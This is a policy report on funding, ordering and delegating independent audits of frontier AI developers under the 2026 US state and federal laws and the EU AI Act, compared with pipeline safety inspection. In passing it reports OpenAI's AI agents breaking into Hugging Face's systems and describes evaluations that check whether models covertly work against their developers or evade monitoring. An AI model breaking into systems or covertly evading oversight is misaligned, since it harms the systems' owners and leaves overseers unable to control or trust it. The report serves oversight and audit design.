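# Paying for and delegating independent audits of frontier AI developers

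## What is an audit of a frontier AI developer, and what does it take to run one?

An audit of a frontier AI developer is an examination of the company's models, records or practices by an outside body that the company does not control. Most laws on the subject define a frontier developer as a company that trains general-purpose AI models with more than a set amount of computation, usually 10^26 operations. Lawmakers put heavier duties on "large" developers, which they define by revenue or spending. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best-known examples. Outsiders have mostly examined these companies at the companies' invitation. Laws and bills of 2026 have started to require or organise such examinations, so someone has to decide who will carry them out and who will pay for them.

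*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest account of what the work would involve. Several of its more than forty authors work for organisations that already evaluate AI models and would gain from the larger market for audits that the paper recommends. The laws define frontier models by a computing threshold. The paper instead counts a model as frontier if its general capabilities are no more than a year behind the best available, because capability bears more directly on risk than computation does. A computing threshold is cruder, but a company can tell before a training run starts whether the run will cross it.

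### What there is to examine

An auditor would naturally start with the model's behaviour, sending it prompts and studying the answers, for instance to learn whether it can write working code for breaking into a computer. The developer also puts safeguards around the model, such as filters that block dangerous requests and replies. To find out what would happen if the filters failed, the auditor needs a version of the model without them, which ordinary customers do not get.

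Prompting a model cannot show whether someone could steal it. The weights are the numbers that make up the trained model, and anyone who copies them can run it without the developer's safeguards. Brundage and colleagues write that at least two frontier companies have already had research secrets stolen. An outsider also cannot see how a company uses its models internally, sometimes with broader permissions than the public product has and sometimes without ever releasing them. The auditor needs records for that, such as release checklists, incident reports and logs of what the computing hardware was doing. Interviews with staff then help show whether the records match what people do.

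The paper recommends that auditors judge the company as a whole, because a finding can be right about one part of it and misleading about the rest, which the paper calls an abstraction error. For example, an auditor might correctly clear the flagship chatbot while a custom version for one client runs with weaker controls. An auditor's approval of a model might also be correct when given but out of date a week later, because the company has given the model a new tool or loosened a filter.

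### Testing, compliance and adequacy

Testing a model is the narrowest and most common kind of work. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. According to METR (2026), OpenAI supplied the final model and a version without guardrails, along with the model's raw chain of thought (the working text it writes before answering) and answers to a questionnaire. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the published post. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) also describes third-party assessment largely as model testing, defining it as evaluation of frontier models to confirm, or add evidence to, claims about safety capabilities and mitigations.

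In a compliance audit, the auditor checks whether the company has followed a statute or its own published safety framework. If a framework commits the developer to finishing certain tests before any release, the auditor would read the release checklist and decision records, repeat some of the tests, and interview the people who signed off. Brundage and colleagues give a hypothetical example of a finding, in which the auditor has "confirmed the release gate was followed for this deployment".

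In an adequacy assessment, the auditor judges whether a company's safeguards are good enough, whatever its framework requires. This matters because a company can keep every promise in a weak framework. A team from Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI models, has agreed to do something of this kind at OpenAI. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, a post by the blogger thezvi, quotes the plan, under which Apollo will assess whether models could covertly work against their developers' intentions and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect it. The team will look for evidence on four claims, including that training did not reward such behaviour and that models have not attempted it during internal use.

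Adequacy is harder to assess than compliance because the assessor has to say how much detection is enough, rather than point to a clause. Brundage and colleagues concede that no accepted and sufficiently detailed set of auditing criteria for frontier AI exists yet.

### The AI Assurance Levels

Two audits with the same conclusion can deserve very different amounts of trust. Brundage and colleagues address this with four AI Assurance Levels, AAL-1 to AAL-4, which describe how confident an auditor is entitled to be. The levels do not measure safety, since an auditor could in principle conclude with high assurance that a company's safeguards are very poor. The table condenses their definitions. "Black-box" access means seeing only a model's inputs and outputs, "white-box" access means seeing everything inside it, and "gray-box" access falls between the two.

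| Level | Time | Access | What the auditor still takes on trust | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Black-box access to several versions of one system, including chains of thought; a few internal documents | Most of what the company states | $300,000–$600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Gray-box access to key systems; safety documentation, decision records and samples of training logs; interviews across departments | That the sampled areas are typical and the company is not actively deceiving the auditor | $1 million or more |
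| AAL-3, high | Several years | White-box access to all models; authority to examine any system or decision; continuous monitoring | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs, hardware checks, unannounced inspections, several independent teams | That nobody has found a wholly new way to evade the checks | Several million dollars a year |

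The biggest change is between AAL-2 and AAL-3. Up to AAL-2, an auditor can find mistakes, sloppiness and selective reporting of good results, but would probably miss a determined fraud. At AAL-3 the auditor should catch most concealment, though the authors think a very sceptical party still would not rely on the result where the stakes were extreme. For those cases they describe AAL-4, a "treaty-grade" confirmation that might one day support an agreement between the United States and China. Their independence rules also tighten at higher levels, and from AAL-3 someone other than the audited company must pay the auditor.

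The authors attach "very high uncertainty" to the cost figures, which are best read as orders of magnitude.

The paper judges that the most rigorous audits had reached AAL-1 as of December 2025, when most evaluators had only the access that any customer has. It considers METR's review of Anthropic's report on sabotage risk from its own model to be among the first audits to reach that level. The paper recommends AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. AAL-3 and AAL-4 were not yet feasible, and the paper guesses that they could become so in early and late 2027, respectively, if heavy investment starts soon.

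Besides money and access, an audit takes people who understand these systems. Such people are scarce, and many of them hold shares in the companies. A small team may also get all the access it asks for and still be unable to read all the material. After OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026, three outside researchers investigated. They had six days on site in total, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), and so much material that they had to hand much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgment they rated well below that of human researchers. (The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI.)

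### Who examines frontier developers now

The US government tests frontier AI models through the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), under agreements with the developers. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on May 5, 2026, and reported that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on models that were still unreleased. Developers often give CAISI versions of their models with safeguards reduced or removed. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported that CAISI's partnerships with OpenAI and Anthropic date from 2024 and continue under updated memoranda. CAISI's stated focus is national security, so its tests cover much less than an auditor could examine.

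The UK AI Security Institute does similar testing before release. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), OpenAI named the American and British institutes as testers of its o3 model, along with the private groups METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs. The private groups also work mostly by invitation. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists model evaluations, most of which are labelled "Partnership". One, on the Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen, is labelled "No company involvement".

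In 2026, some of this work began to cover whole companies rather than single models. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, each participating developer shared its most capable internal model and information about how it used and monitored AI internally. METR designed the exercise to be repeated periodically, regardless of product launches. The participants decided which of their non-public information could appear in the public report.

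Anthropic has given outside evaluators the deepest access so far. In October it gave six METR employees office space, company hardware and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of its own risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Customer data, legally privileged material and the model's architecture are off limits. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings on risk, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR may dispute in public. Other evaluators get less. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit that is reviewing one chapter of an Anthropic risk report, needs the company's approval to publish. Anthropic says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it made the arrangement because some information relevant to safety would help malicious actors or competitors, so outsiders have to read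 it on the public's behalf.

OpenAI followed on November 16 with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The four have different jobs. METR will look at alignment (whether a model does what its developers intend) and monitoring, with a focus on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, while Goodfire will analyse models during training to help debug them. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* noted that the "primary audience" for Goodfire's work is OpenAI's own researchers. That makes the work closer to an engineering service than to an audit.

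Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the terms of the group's access in unusual detail. Its staff get six weeks with a handful of models, raw chains of thought, selected internal evaluations and safety documents. OpenAI approves each staff member, decides on requests for more access and may ask for redactions. Transluce cannot publish results on models that OpenAI uses only internally, but a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full findings. Transluce states that this is not "employee-level" access, although OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee-like access" in September.

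Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, complained in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four groups seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluations exist and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the groups over time. But by then more than a hundred people had signed a partial standard, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), which calls for evaluators to keep full editorial control and to refuse any payment that depends on their findings.

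By the paper's definitions, Transluce's pilot looks like AAL-1 with some AAL-2 documents. METR's position at Anthropic is probably closer to AAL-2, and METR can't see the model's architecture, which rules out the white-box access of AAL-3. These are inferences from the published terms, and the quality of the eventual reports could change them.

### Four questions and three terms

Any audit arrangement can be described by who orders the audit, who chooses the auditor, who performs the audit, and who pays. No law required OpenAI to hold the Transluce pilot, though OpenAI links its programme to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of pledges that it and other AI companies signed in September. OpenAI chose Transluce, and Transluce's staff do the work. Transluce takes no fee, and OpenAI covers computing costs and equipment.

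A legislature may order an audit but let the company pick the auditor and pay it directly, an arrangement known as auditee-pays. An auditor that hopes to be hired again next year then has a reason to be lenient, even if this year's fee does not depend on the result.

Accreditation restricts the choice of auditor. It formally recognises that a body is competent and independent enough to audit, and whoever grants it can withdraw it. Brundage and colleagues propose an accreditation programme with tiers and specialist endorsements. They also want an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the board that oversees the auditors of American public companies.

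A regulator delegates when it hands inspections to another body but keeps some or all of the power to decide and enforce. METR works inside Anthropic under an agreement with the company, which is not delegation because no regulator gave METR the task.

A user fee is a charge on regulated companies that pays for their own regulation. Developers pay, as they do under auditee-pays, but the money goes to a public authority under a fixed rule. That authority can employ inspectors or hire an auditor the developer did not pick.

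## Who orders, performs and pays for audits under the laws and bills of 2026?

In July 2026 Illinois became the first US state to require audits of frontier developers. California passed two laws about AI auditors in September, but developers there don't have to hire one. New York doesn't require audits either, though it will charge developers for the cost of regulating them. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, goes furthest: it would require continuing assessment of the biggest companies by private bodies licensed by the federal government. In Illinois and California, and under the federal bill, developers choose their own auditors and pay them directly.

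### Illinois requires a compliance audit every year

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires large frontier developers to retain a third party each year to audit them. The requirement takes effect on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after a developer first qualifies, whichever is later. The act uses the common threshold of 10^26 operations and counts a developer as large if it and its affiliates together took in more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. California and New York law have no analogous requirement, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). Advocates had pushed for one in both states, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*, but neither final law includes it.

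The auditor must check compliance with Section 10 of the act, which requires the developer to write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. This is the risk that a model materially contributes to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The act counts only certain routes to such harm, such as expert help with weapons or a cyberattack that no human is overseeing. Section 10 also requires a transparency report with each new model and regular summaries, sent to the state, of the risks from internal use. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes the audit as covering the developer's obligations under the act in general, but the statute's wording is narrower. The rules on reporting safety incidents and protecting whistleblowers are in other sections, so an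 auditor could meet the statute's audit requirement without looking at either.

This is a compliance audit. The auditor reports whether the developer "has substantially complied", explains any material deviation and recommends improvements. Section 10 lists ten subjects that a framework must address, including risk thresholds, mitigations and the security of model weights, but sets no minimum standard for any of them, so a developer that set lenient thresholds and applied them faithfully would pass. The auditor has some room to judge quality in one area, because the report must assess internal controls in detail, including whether the senior staff responsible for the framework have the power to carry it out.

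Nobody in the state government approves the auditor. The act requires "demonstrated competence", including experience employing or contracting with people with technical expertise in frontier model safety. An accounting firm that had brought in a few such people for earlier work might well qualify. The auditor must also follow generally accepted auditing standards and best practices, which is odd because the field still lacks detailed criteria of its own. Unless someone writes such criteria before 2028, the first auditors will have a lot of freedom to decide what a proper audit is.

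The act's independence rules bar the developer and the auditor from having a financial interest in each other, and bar the developer from making any payment, or its amount, depend on the results. The act does not limit how many years the same auditor can serve or expressly stop it from selling other services to its client. A court might treat a large consulting contract as a financial interest, but the act does not define the term. The usual problem with developers paying their own auditors therefore remains, because an auditor that wants next year's contract has a reason to please the developer.

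Access could be a bigger limitation. The auditor may see "all materials reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of documents the developer has published. The developer can forbid copying and note-taking and can require the auditor to read everything on its premises. The act does not mention interviews with staff or access to computer systems, and an auditor limited to documents would have trouble checking whether they are true. It is also unclear whether "materials" would include a model with its safeguards removed.

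Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. It also sends the redacted copy to the attorney general and to the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security, which administers the act. The developer may redact whatever is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, as long as it describes and justifies each redaction. Officials who ask for the report also get access "with redactions", so the regulator might never read the complete findings. The act exempts any unredacted report held by the state from public records requests, which suggests that legislators expected the state to obtain some, but Section 10 gives officials no right to demand one.

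Only the attorney general can sue a developer that skips its audit. The Illinois General Assembly capped the penalty at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Brundage and colleagues put the cost of an audit at their second assurance level, AAL-2, at $1 million or more, so an audit of that depth would cost a developer at least as much as the first fine. The developer would probably worry more about bad publicity than about the fine, though. A cheaper audit would also satisfy the act, which doesn't specify how deep the auditor has to go.

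From the start of 2027, a year before audits begin, a large frontier developer must file a disclosure statement and pay a fee before it builds, releases or runs a frontier model in Illinois. The statement gives the company's names, addresses and contacts. If the company is privately held, the statement must also list everyone who owns at least 5 percent of it or did so in the past five years. The company must renew the statement every year. A company that fails to file, or to correct false information, faces a civil penalty of $1,000 a day, and the agency can also levy an amount equal to any fees owed.

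The agency charges large developers a fee to cover what it expects to spend on administering the whole act in the current year, plus any deficit from earlier years. Each developer pays a pro rata share of that total, but the act does not specify whether "pro rata" means equal shares or shares that depend on something like revenue. The fees are generally nonrefundable, and the act has no rule for returning a surplus.

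In Illinois, developers pay their auditors directly and also pay the state a user fee, two arrangements that people usually present as alternatives. The fee covers work such as keeping the list of developers, reviewing incident reports and, from 2029, writing an annual report. It doesn't pay for audits, and the act doesn't provide for inspections by the agency's own staff. The fee could, however, pay for agency staff who can tell a good audit report from a bad one.

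### California recognises auditors but orders no audits

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405 on September 9, 2026. CIO Dive described the pair as a framework for independent evaluation and audits of AI models. SB 813 creates a designation for auditors with proven expertise, and AB 1405 creates a register for auditors generally. California's Government Operations Agency will run both.

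The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), calls a designated auditor an independent verification organization (IVO). By January 1, 2028, the agency must publish application requirements and criteria and decide how it would suspend or terminate a designation. Applicants will submit their qualifications and the benchmarks and methods they propose to use. The law sets no deadline for naming the first IVO. It also states that it does not require any developer to engage an IVO or undergo an audit as a condition of operating in California.

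A developer that wants an audit chooses its own auditor and may pay it "reasonable market rates", provided that the payment does not depend on the result. Designation is a kind of accreditation, which the agency can withdraw for reasons such as a conflict of interest, a misrepresentation or a lapse in cybersecurity. The agency will see little of the audit work itself, because an IVO's annual report to the agency and the legislature covers its methods, its funding and any changes to its application, but need not include findings about any developer. The working groups that advise on the criteria must include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies, so some of the firms that IVOs may examine will help advise on what an IVO must be able to do.

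Under SB 813, a developer might volunteer for an audit because it could help in court. If someone sues over harm from an AI model, the fact that an audit met a standard identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of," the case. Earlier versions of the bill offered developers much more protection, according to the official digests preserved in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). In one version, the attorney general would have designated private "multistakeholder regulatory organizations" for renewable three-year terms to certify AI models and withdraw certification from models that fell short. The developer of a certified model would have had a rebuttable presumption of reasonable care in lawsuits over injury or property damage, meaning that the court would assume it had been careful unless the plaintiff showed otherwise.

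The presumption disappeared when legislators rewrote the bill around a new California AI Standards and Safety Commission, which would have designated the IVOs in place of the attorney general. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026), an analysis of the January 2026 version, lists Fathom, an organisation that promotes independent verification of AI, as the bill's source. The commission could initially have charged applicants and IVOs for its reasonable costs. According to the digests at CalMatters, later amendments removed that power, then eliminated the commission and gave the remaining work to the Government Operations Agency. The enacted law contains no fee and no appropriation, so the agency will have to fund the work from its existing budget or a later one.

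Amendments also removed much of the bill's connection to whether a developer's safeguards are adequate. An earlier version, described in a California State Assembly committee analysis, still had the commission and defined a covered audit as either a check on whether an AI system complies with state law or an assessment of the system against an "advanced safety standard". The enacted definition includes only audits of the controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. An IVO's designation rests on expertise in assessing risk, and a developer can still hire one to assess whether its safeguards are good enough, but the state has not written a standard for that assessment.

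AB 1405 is stricter about who may sell audits. According to the text at CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the agency must open an AI Auditor Registry by January 1, 2029, and from that date only registered auditors may offer, sell or conduct covered AI audits. To register, an auditor must supply contact details, a list of the California laws under which it audits, any certifications it holds and a description of its procedures. The agency does not test auditors' competence, and the registry must carry a notice that registration is not an endorsement. Members of the public can report misconduct, and the agency can remove an auditor after notice and a chance to fix the problem or contest the decision.

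Auditors, rather than developers, pay for the registry through an annual fee that cannot exceed the reasonable cost of running the scheme. They will presumably pass some of the fee on to their clients, but a developer that never hires an auditor pays nothing toward the registry.

California's independence rules cover several situations that the Illinois act does not. Under AB 1405, an auditor may not evaluate a system or process that it helped to build. It also may not assign anyone who, in the previous 12 months, worked for the audited company with material responsibility for the subject of the audit. During an audit, the people working on it may not seek or negotiate for a job with the company. An earlier version would also have barred them from taking such a job for 12 months afterwards. Without that rule, an auditor can join the company soon after signing the report, and developers are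 likely to want to hire auditors because so few people can do this work.

The law treats licensed accountants who follow their own profession's rules as meeting its requirements on independence and on the contents of reports. The California Board of Accountancy investigates complaints against them. This separate treatment makes it easier for accounting firms to enter the market, although they would still have to find people who understand frontier models.

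Audits in Illinois begin a year before California's registry has to be open, and possibly before California has designated any IVO. Once California has designated IVOs, those designations could serve as evidence of "demonstrated competence" in Illinois, which has no scheme of its own for checking it.

### New York charges developers for their regulation

New York's RAISE Act requires large frontier developers to register and pay a share of the regulator's costs, but not to undergo an audit. The requirement is in section 1428 of the General Business Law (New York State Senate, *Large frontier developer disclosure*, 2026), which takes effect on January 1, 2027. From then on, a large developer cannot develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York unless it has a current disclosure statement on file with the state and pays its required share. The statement covers much the same information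 as the one in Illinois, but the developer renews it every two years rather than annually, or sooner if ownership of the model or the information in the statement changes.

After notice and a hearing, the state can impose a penalty of $1,000 for each day a developer fails to file or to correct false information. A full year of penalties would total $365,000, less than 0.1% of the revenue of a company just above the $500 million threshold. The prohibition on operating without a statement is a more serious threat, if the state is willing to enforce it. For unpaid assessments, the state can levy an amount equal to what the developer owes.

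Section 1428 requires large developers to pay "in pro rata shares" for the operating expenses of administering the law, including all direct and indirect costs. It gives no formula, so the Department of Financial Services, which houses the new AI office, must decide how to calculate the shares. With only a handful of companies to bill, choosing between equal shares and shares based on size could make a company's payment several times larger or smaller. The shared costs are fairly broad, since indirect costs would normally include things like office space and legal support. But the obligations that the money helps administer do not include audits.

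### The FRONTIER Act would add adequacy assessments

The federal bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), has two levels of audit for two sizes of company. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced it in July 2026, after an earlier draft called the Great American AI Act. A large frontier developer is one that, over the previous 36 months, had more than $50 million in gross revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. For a very large one, the figures are $5 billion and $10 billion. Because a company must meet both thresholds, one that spent billions on training but sold almost nothing would escape both levels of audit. It would also escape the Illinois audit requirement, which depends only on revenue.

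Large developers would undergo an annual compliance audit, starting a year after enactment. Much of the language matches the Illinois act almost word for word, including the ban on financial interests and on payments that depend on the results. The auditor would not need a licence, but would have a right to timely access to personnel and systems as well as records, which fixes one of the Illinois act's weaker points. The audit would also have a little more substance, because the Commerce Department would have to issue minimum requirements for the frameworks that auditors check against. A violation could cost up to $1 million for each day it continued.

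Very large developers would also need an IVO. The IVO would assess whether the company's framework, governance, monitoring and mitigations are adequate, including for models the company uses only internally. The duty would begin a year after the government first licensed an IVO with capacity to take on an engagement, or 90 days after the developer first qualified as very large, whichever came later. If no suitable organisation ever applied for a licence, no developer would have to undergo an adequacy assessment.

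The bill's standard of adequacy is "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", which it defines as mitigation that ensures that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each. This standard sets how much safety is enough, but it is difficult to apply. An IVO that is good at testing for dangerous capabilities has no special knowledge of how much a model will add to medical research or economic growth. A sufficiently optimistic forecast of the benefits could also justify a lot of risk. The Commerce Department would have to address much of this in its rules on what an assessment must contain.

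The reporting schedule is much tighter than in any of the state laws. The IVO would decide how often to report, but at least every six months, and would send each report to the Commerce Department and the developer at the same time, so the developer would have no formal chance to soften it first. The developer would have 14 days to tell the IVO what it was doing about the recommendations, and the IVO would then have seven days to give an opinion on whether that was adequate. The developer would have to send the department a further report, including that opinion, within 30 days of the original assessment. The public would get a redacted version in the same period, and the department could see the full report and supporting material on request.

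Between regular reports, if new information led the IVO to conclude that an earlier favourable finding no longer held, it would have seven days to report this to both sides. If it found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to refer the matter to the secretary of commerce within 72 hours. The secretary could then suspend or restrict the model's development, deployment or internal use.

The department's under secretary for AI security, a post the bill would create, could also order an ad hoc assessment at any time to reproduce earlier findings, check whether the developer had made recommended corrections, or examine a significant change in risk. A safety incident or a "substantial modification" of a model would count as such a change. The under secretary could direct the order either to the developer, which would then obtain an assessment, or to a licensed IVO. The clause does not specify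 who would pay if the order went to an IVO.

This comes close to delegation. The government would license the assessors, set minimum requirements for their work, receive their reports and keep the power to enforce. But the developer would still choose which licensed IVO to hire. The FRONTIER Act leaves the detailed rules on conflicts of interest and funding to regulation. It bans result-dependent payment for compliance auditors but does not expressly extend that ban to IVOs. An applicant for a licence would have to demonstrate "its independence from the artificial intelligence industry", which could be difficult for an organisation that gets most of its income from AI companies. The bill also does not prevent a developer from replacing a strict IVO with a more lenient one, although the department would already have the strict IVO's reports.

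The licensing rules would partly offset the client's influence by giving an IVO good reason to report problems in writing even when its client would rather it did not. The under secretary would have to revoke an IVO's licence if it lost its independence, departed materially from its plan, let its methods become obsolete, or had verified a model that turned out to fall below the acceptable level. In the last case, the IVO could keep its licence only by showing that it had reported the problem and recommended adequate corrections, and that the developer had failed to make them.

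That reason depends on how credible the threat of revocation is. If there were only two or three capable IVOs, an official might hesitate to shut one down, because the others might not be able to take over its clients. The bill would require the Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, to report every year on the number of IVOs and their capacity and independence. An IVO could also subcontract parts of an assessment to specialists while remaining responsible for the whole, which might help smaller evaluation groups contribute without becoming full-scale auditors.

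Lawsuits would do very little to keep IVOs careful. The bill would make a licensed IVO immune from claims over losses that result when a catastrophic risk from a model it assessed materialises. The only exception is for death or serious physical injury caused by the IVO's wilful misconduct, so someone who lost only property could recover nothing from the IVO, however careless it had been. To use the exception, a plaintiff would need clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard of proof than is usual in civil cases. An IVO that acted consistently with its legal obligations and the government's guidance could not be guilty of wilful misconduct.

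There is a practical argument for giving assessors some protection from liability. A catastrophic incident could cause more than $1 billion of damage, while even the deeper audits that Brundage and colleagues describe would bring in only several million dollars a year. A small evaluator probably could not insure itself against that loss and might decide not to apply for a licence. But this argument would also support a cap on damages, or immunity for honest mistakes only. The bill goes further by protecting recklessness that falls short of wilful misconduct, and it leaves disciplining bad assessors almost entirely to the official who issues the licences.

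Under the FRONTIER Act, developers would pay the government much less than the system would cost to run. The bill's registration clause has the under secretary collect enough in fees from large developers to cover the expenses of "this subsection", which deals only with disclosure statements and the public list of developers. Licensing IVOs, reading their reports and ordering ad hoc assessments would need separate funding, such as an annual appropriation. The Illinois and New York fees, by comparison, cover the cost of administering each state's entire law. The federal bill does have a stiffer penalty than the states, at $10,000 a day, for operating without a statement, filing false information or paying late.

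If Congress passed the bill, the department would have 180 days to write its licensing rules, and the year's wait would begin only after it had licensed the first IVO with capacity. If the department took the full 180 days, very large developers would not have to retain an IVO for at least about a year and a half.

The bill's published text, dated July 22, 2026, still has blanks for its number and committee. If the bill does not become law before the 119th Congress ends on January 3, 2027, it will lapse and its supporters would have to reintroduce it. If a federal law of this kind passed without preempting the state laws, developers might not need two separate compliance audits. The Illinois act allows a company to comply through a designated federal law if that law's requirements, including those for independent audits, are substantially equivalent or stricter.

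### The EU's appointed experts and the White House accord

The European Union gives a public authority the choices that American legislators have left to developers. Under Article 92 of the EU AI Act, the European Commission's AI Office can evaluate a general-purpose AI model if the company hasn't given it enough information to assess compliance, or to investigate systemic risks. The Commission may appoint independent experts to do this and can require the company to provide access to the model, including its source code. This is full delegation, because the Commission decides when to examine a model, picks the examiners and keeps the power to act on what they find. But Article 92 doesn't charge companies a fee or require regular audits, and a company might go for years without an audit.

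The White House Accord on Super Intelligence includes a pledge to have an external auditor, but the accord is voluntary. A company that never appointed an auditor, or gave the auditor very little to look at, would break its pledge but would not break the law.

The table compares the binding laws and the federal bill.

| Instrument | Who orders the audit | Who chooses the auditor | Who performs it | Who pays for it | What developers pay the government |
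|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | The statute, every year from 2028 | The developer | A third party with "demonstrated competence"; no licence | The developer | Pro rata share of the cost of administering the whole act |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Nobody; audits are voluntary under these laws | The developer | A designated IVO or another auditor; registration compulsory for covered audits from 2029 | The developer, if it wants an audit | Nothing; auditors pay a registration fee |
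| New York RAISE Act | Nobody | – | – | – | Pro rata share of the cost of administering the law |
| FRONTIER Act, large developers | The statute, every year | The developer | A competent third party; no licence | The developer | A fee covering only the cost of registration |
| FRONTIER Act, very large developers (in addition) | The statute, with reports at least every six months; the under secretary can order extra assessments | The developer, from among licensed IVOs | A federally licensed IVO | The developer retains the IVO; payment for some ad hoc assessments is unspecified | The same registration fee |
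| EU AI Act, Article 92 | The AI Office, case by case | The European Commission | AI Office staff or appointed experts | Article 92 does not charge the developer | No fee under Article 92 |

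## How does US pipeline inspection combine state agents with fees on operators?

A small federal agency, the Pipeline and Hazardous Materials Safety Administration (PHMSA) in the Department of Transportation, and a larger group of state inspectors oversee pipeline safety in the United States. Fees on pipeline companies fund much of the work of both. Congress set up the partnership with the states in 1968 and added the fee in 1986. PHMSA publishes a rate per mile, whereas New York and Illinois have told AI developers to pay "pro rata" shares of a regulator's costs without saying how to calculate them.

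The US pipeline network is about 3.3 million miles long, according to the Congressional Research Service's *DOT's Federal Pipeline Safety Program* (2025). About 300,000 miles are gas transmission lines, which carry gas over long distances. Another 2.35 million miles are distribution pipes, which bring gas to homes and businesses. In February 2025, PHMSA had 232 inspection and enforcement staff, and the states had 450 inspectors, to oversee nearly 3,000 companies.

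States inspect more than 85% of the pipeline mileage, according to the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Trump's Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Announces $86 Million in Grants* (2025). But distribution pipes alone make up 71% of the network, and most of them run within a single state, so the 85% figure is a poor guide to who inspects the long-distance lines.

### Certified states, agreements and interstate agents

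A state can take part in three ways, which differ in the pipelines they cover and in who punishes violations.

Most states use certification, which covers intrastate pipelines (those that operate within one state). Under Title 49 of the U.S. Code, a state agency must certify to the secretary of transportation every year that it has adopted the federal safety standards, can impose penalties similar to the federal ones, and has enough inspectors. While the certification is in force, PHMSA generally can't set or enforce standards for the pipelines that the state regulates. The state may add stricter rules if they are compatible with the federal minimum.

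Certification gives a state more independence than delegation usually does. PHMSA doesn't review a certified state's individual cases, and the state enforces its own law rather than acting in PHMSA's name. PHMSA can take over again if the state does the job badly. The certification must also cover inspections by state employees who meet federal qualifications, so a state couldn't hand the whole job to a private firm.

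A state that can't meet the conditions for certification may sign an agreement instead. It then inspects intrastate pipelines and reports probable violations to PHMSA, which decides whether to act. A certified state may also need an agreement for pipelines that its own law doesn't give it enough power over. Virginia's regulator, for example, inspects some municipal gas systems and forwards the results to PHMSA for enforcement, according to the Virginia State Corporation Commission's *Pipeline Safety Program Metrics*.

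The federal government regulates the safety of interstate pipelines, and federal law preempts state safety standards for them, apart from rules on notifying pipeline operators before digging. PHMSA can make a certified state its "interstate agent" to inspect these lines and report what it finds, but the U.S. Code bars the secretary from delegating enforcement on them to a state. Before signing an agreement with a state to act as agent, the secretary must determine in writing that, among other things, the extra work won't harm the state's oversight of intrastate pipelines.

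The law also keeps PHMSA from ignoring a state's reports. When a state working under either kind of agreement reports a violation, the secretary has 60 days to take enforcement action or explain in writing why not. PHMSA can still disagree with the state inspector, but there will be a record of its decision not to act.

The table shows how many agencies take part. Its figures come from PHMSA's *Appendix F* (2022) for natural gas and *Appendix F* (2018) for hazardous liquids such as oil and gasoline. One agency can appear in more than one row.

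| Arrangement | Pipelines | Who inspects | Who enforces | Gas agencies, 2022 | Hazardous liquid agencies, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certification | Intrastate | The state | The state | 51 | 15 |
| Agreement | Intrastate | The state | PHMSA | 2 | None listed |
| Interstate agent | Interstate | The state, alongside PHMSA | PHMSA | 8 | 5 |

The 51 certified gas agencies come from 48 states (all but Alaska and Hawaii), Washington, DC, and Puerto Rico. Arkansas has two. Far fewer states take part in the liquid programme, because states have far fewer miles of liquid pipeline than gas pipeline.

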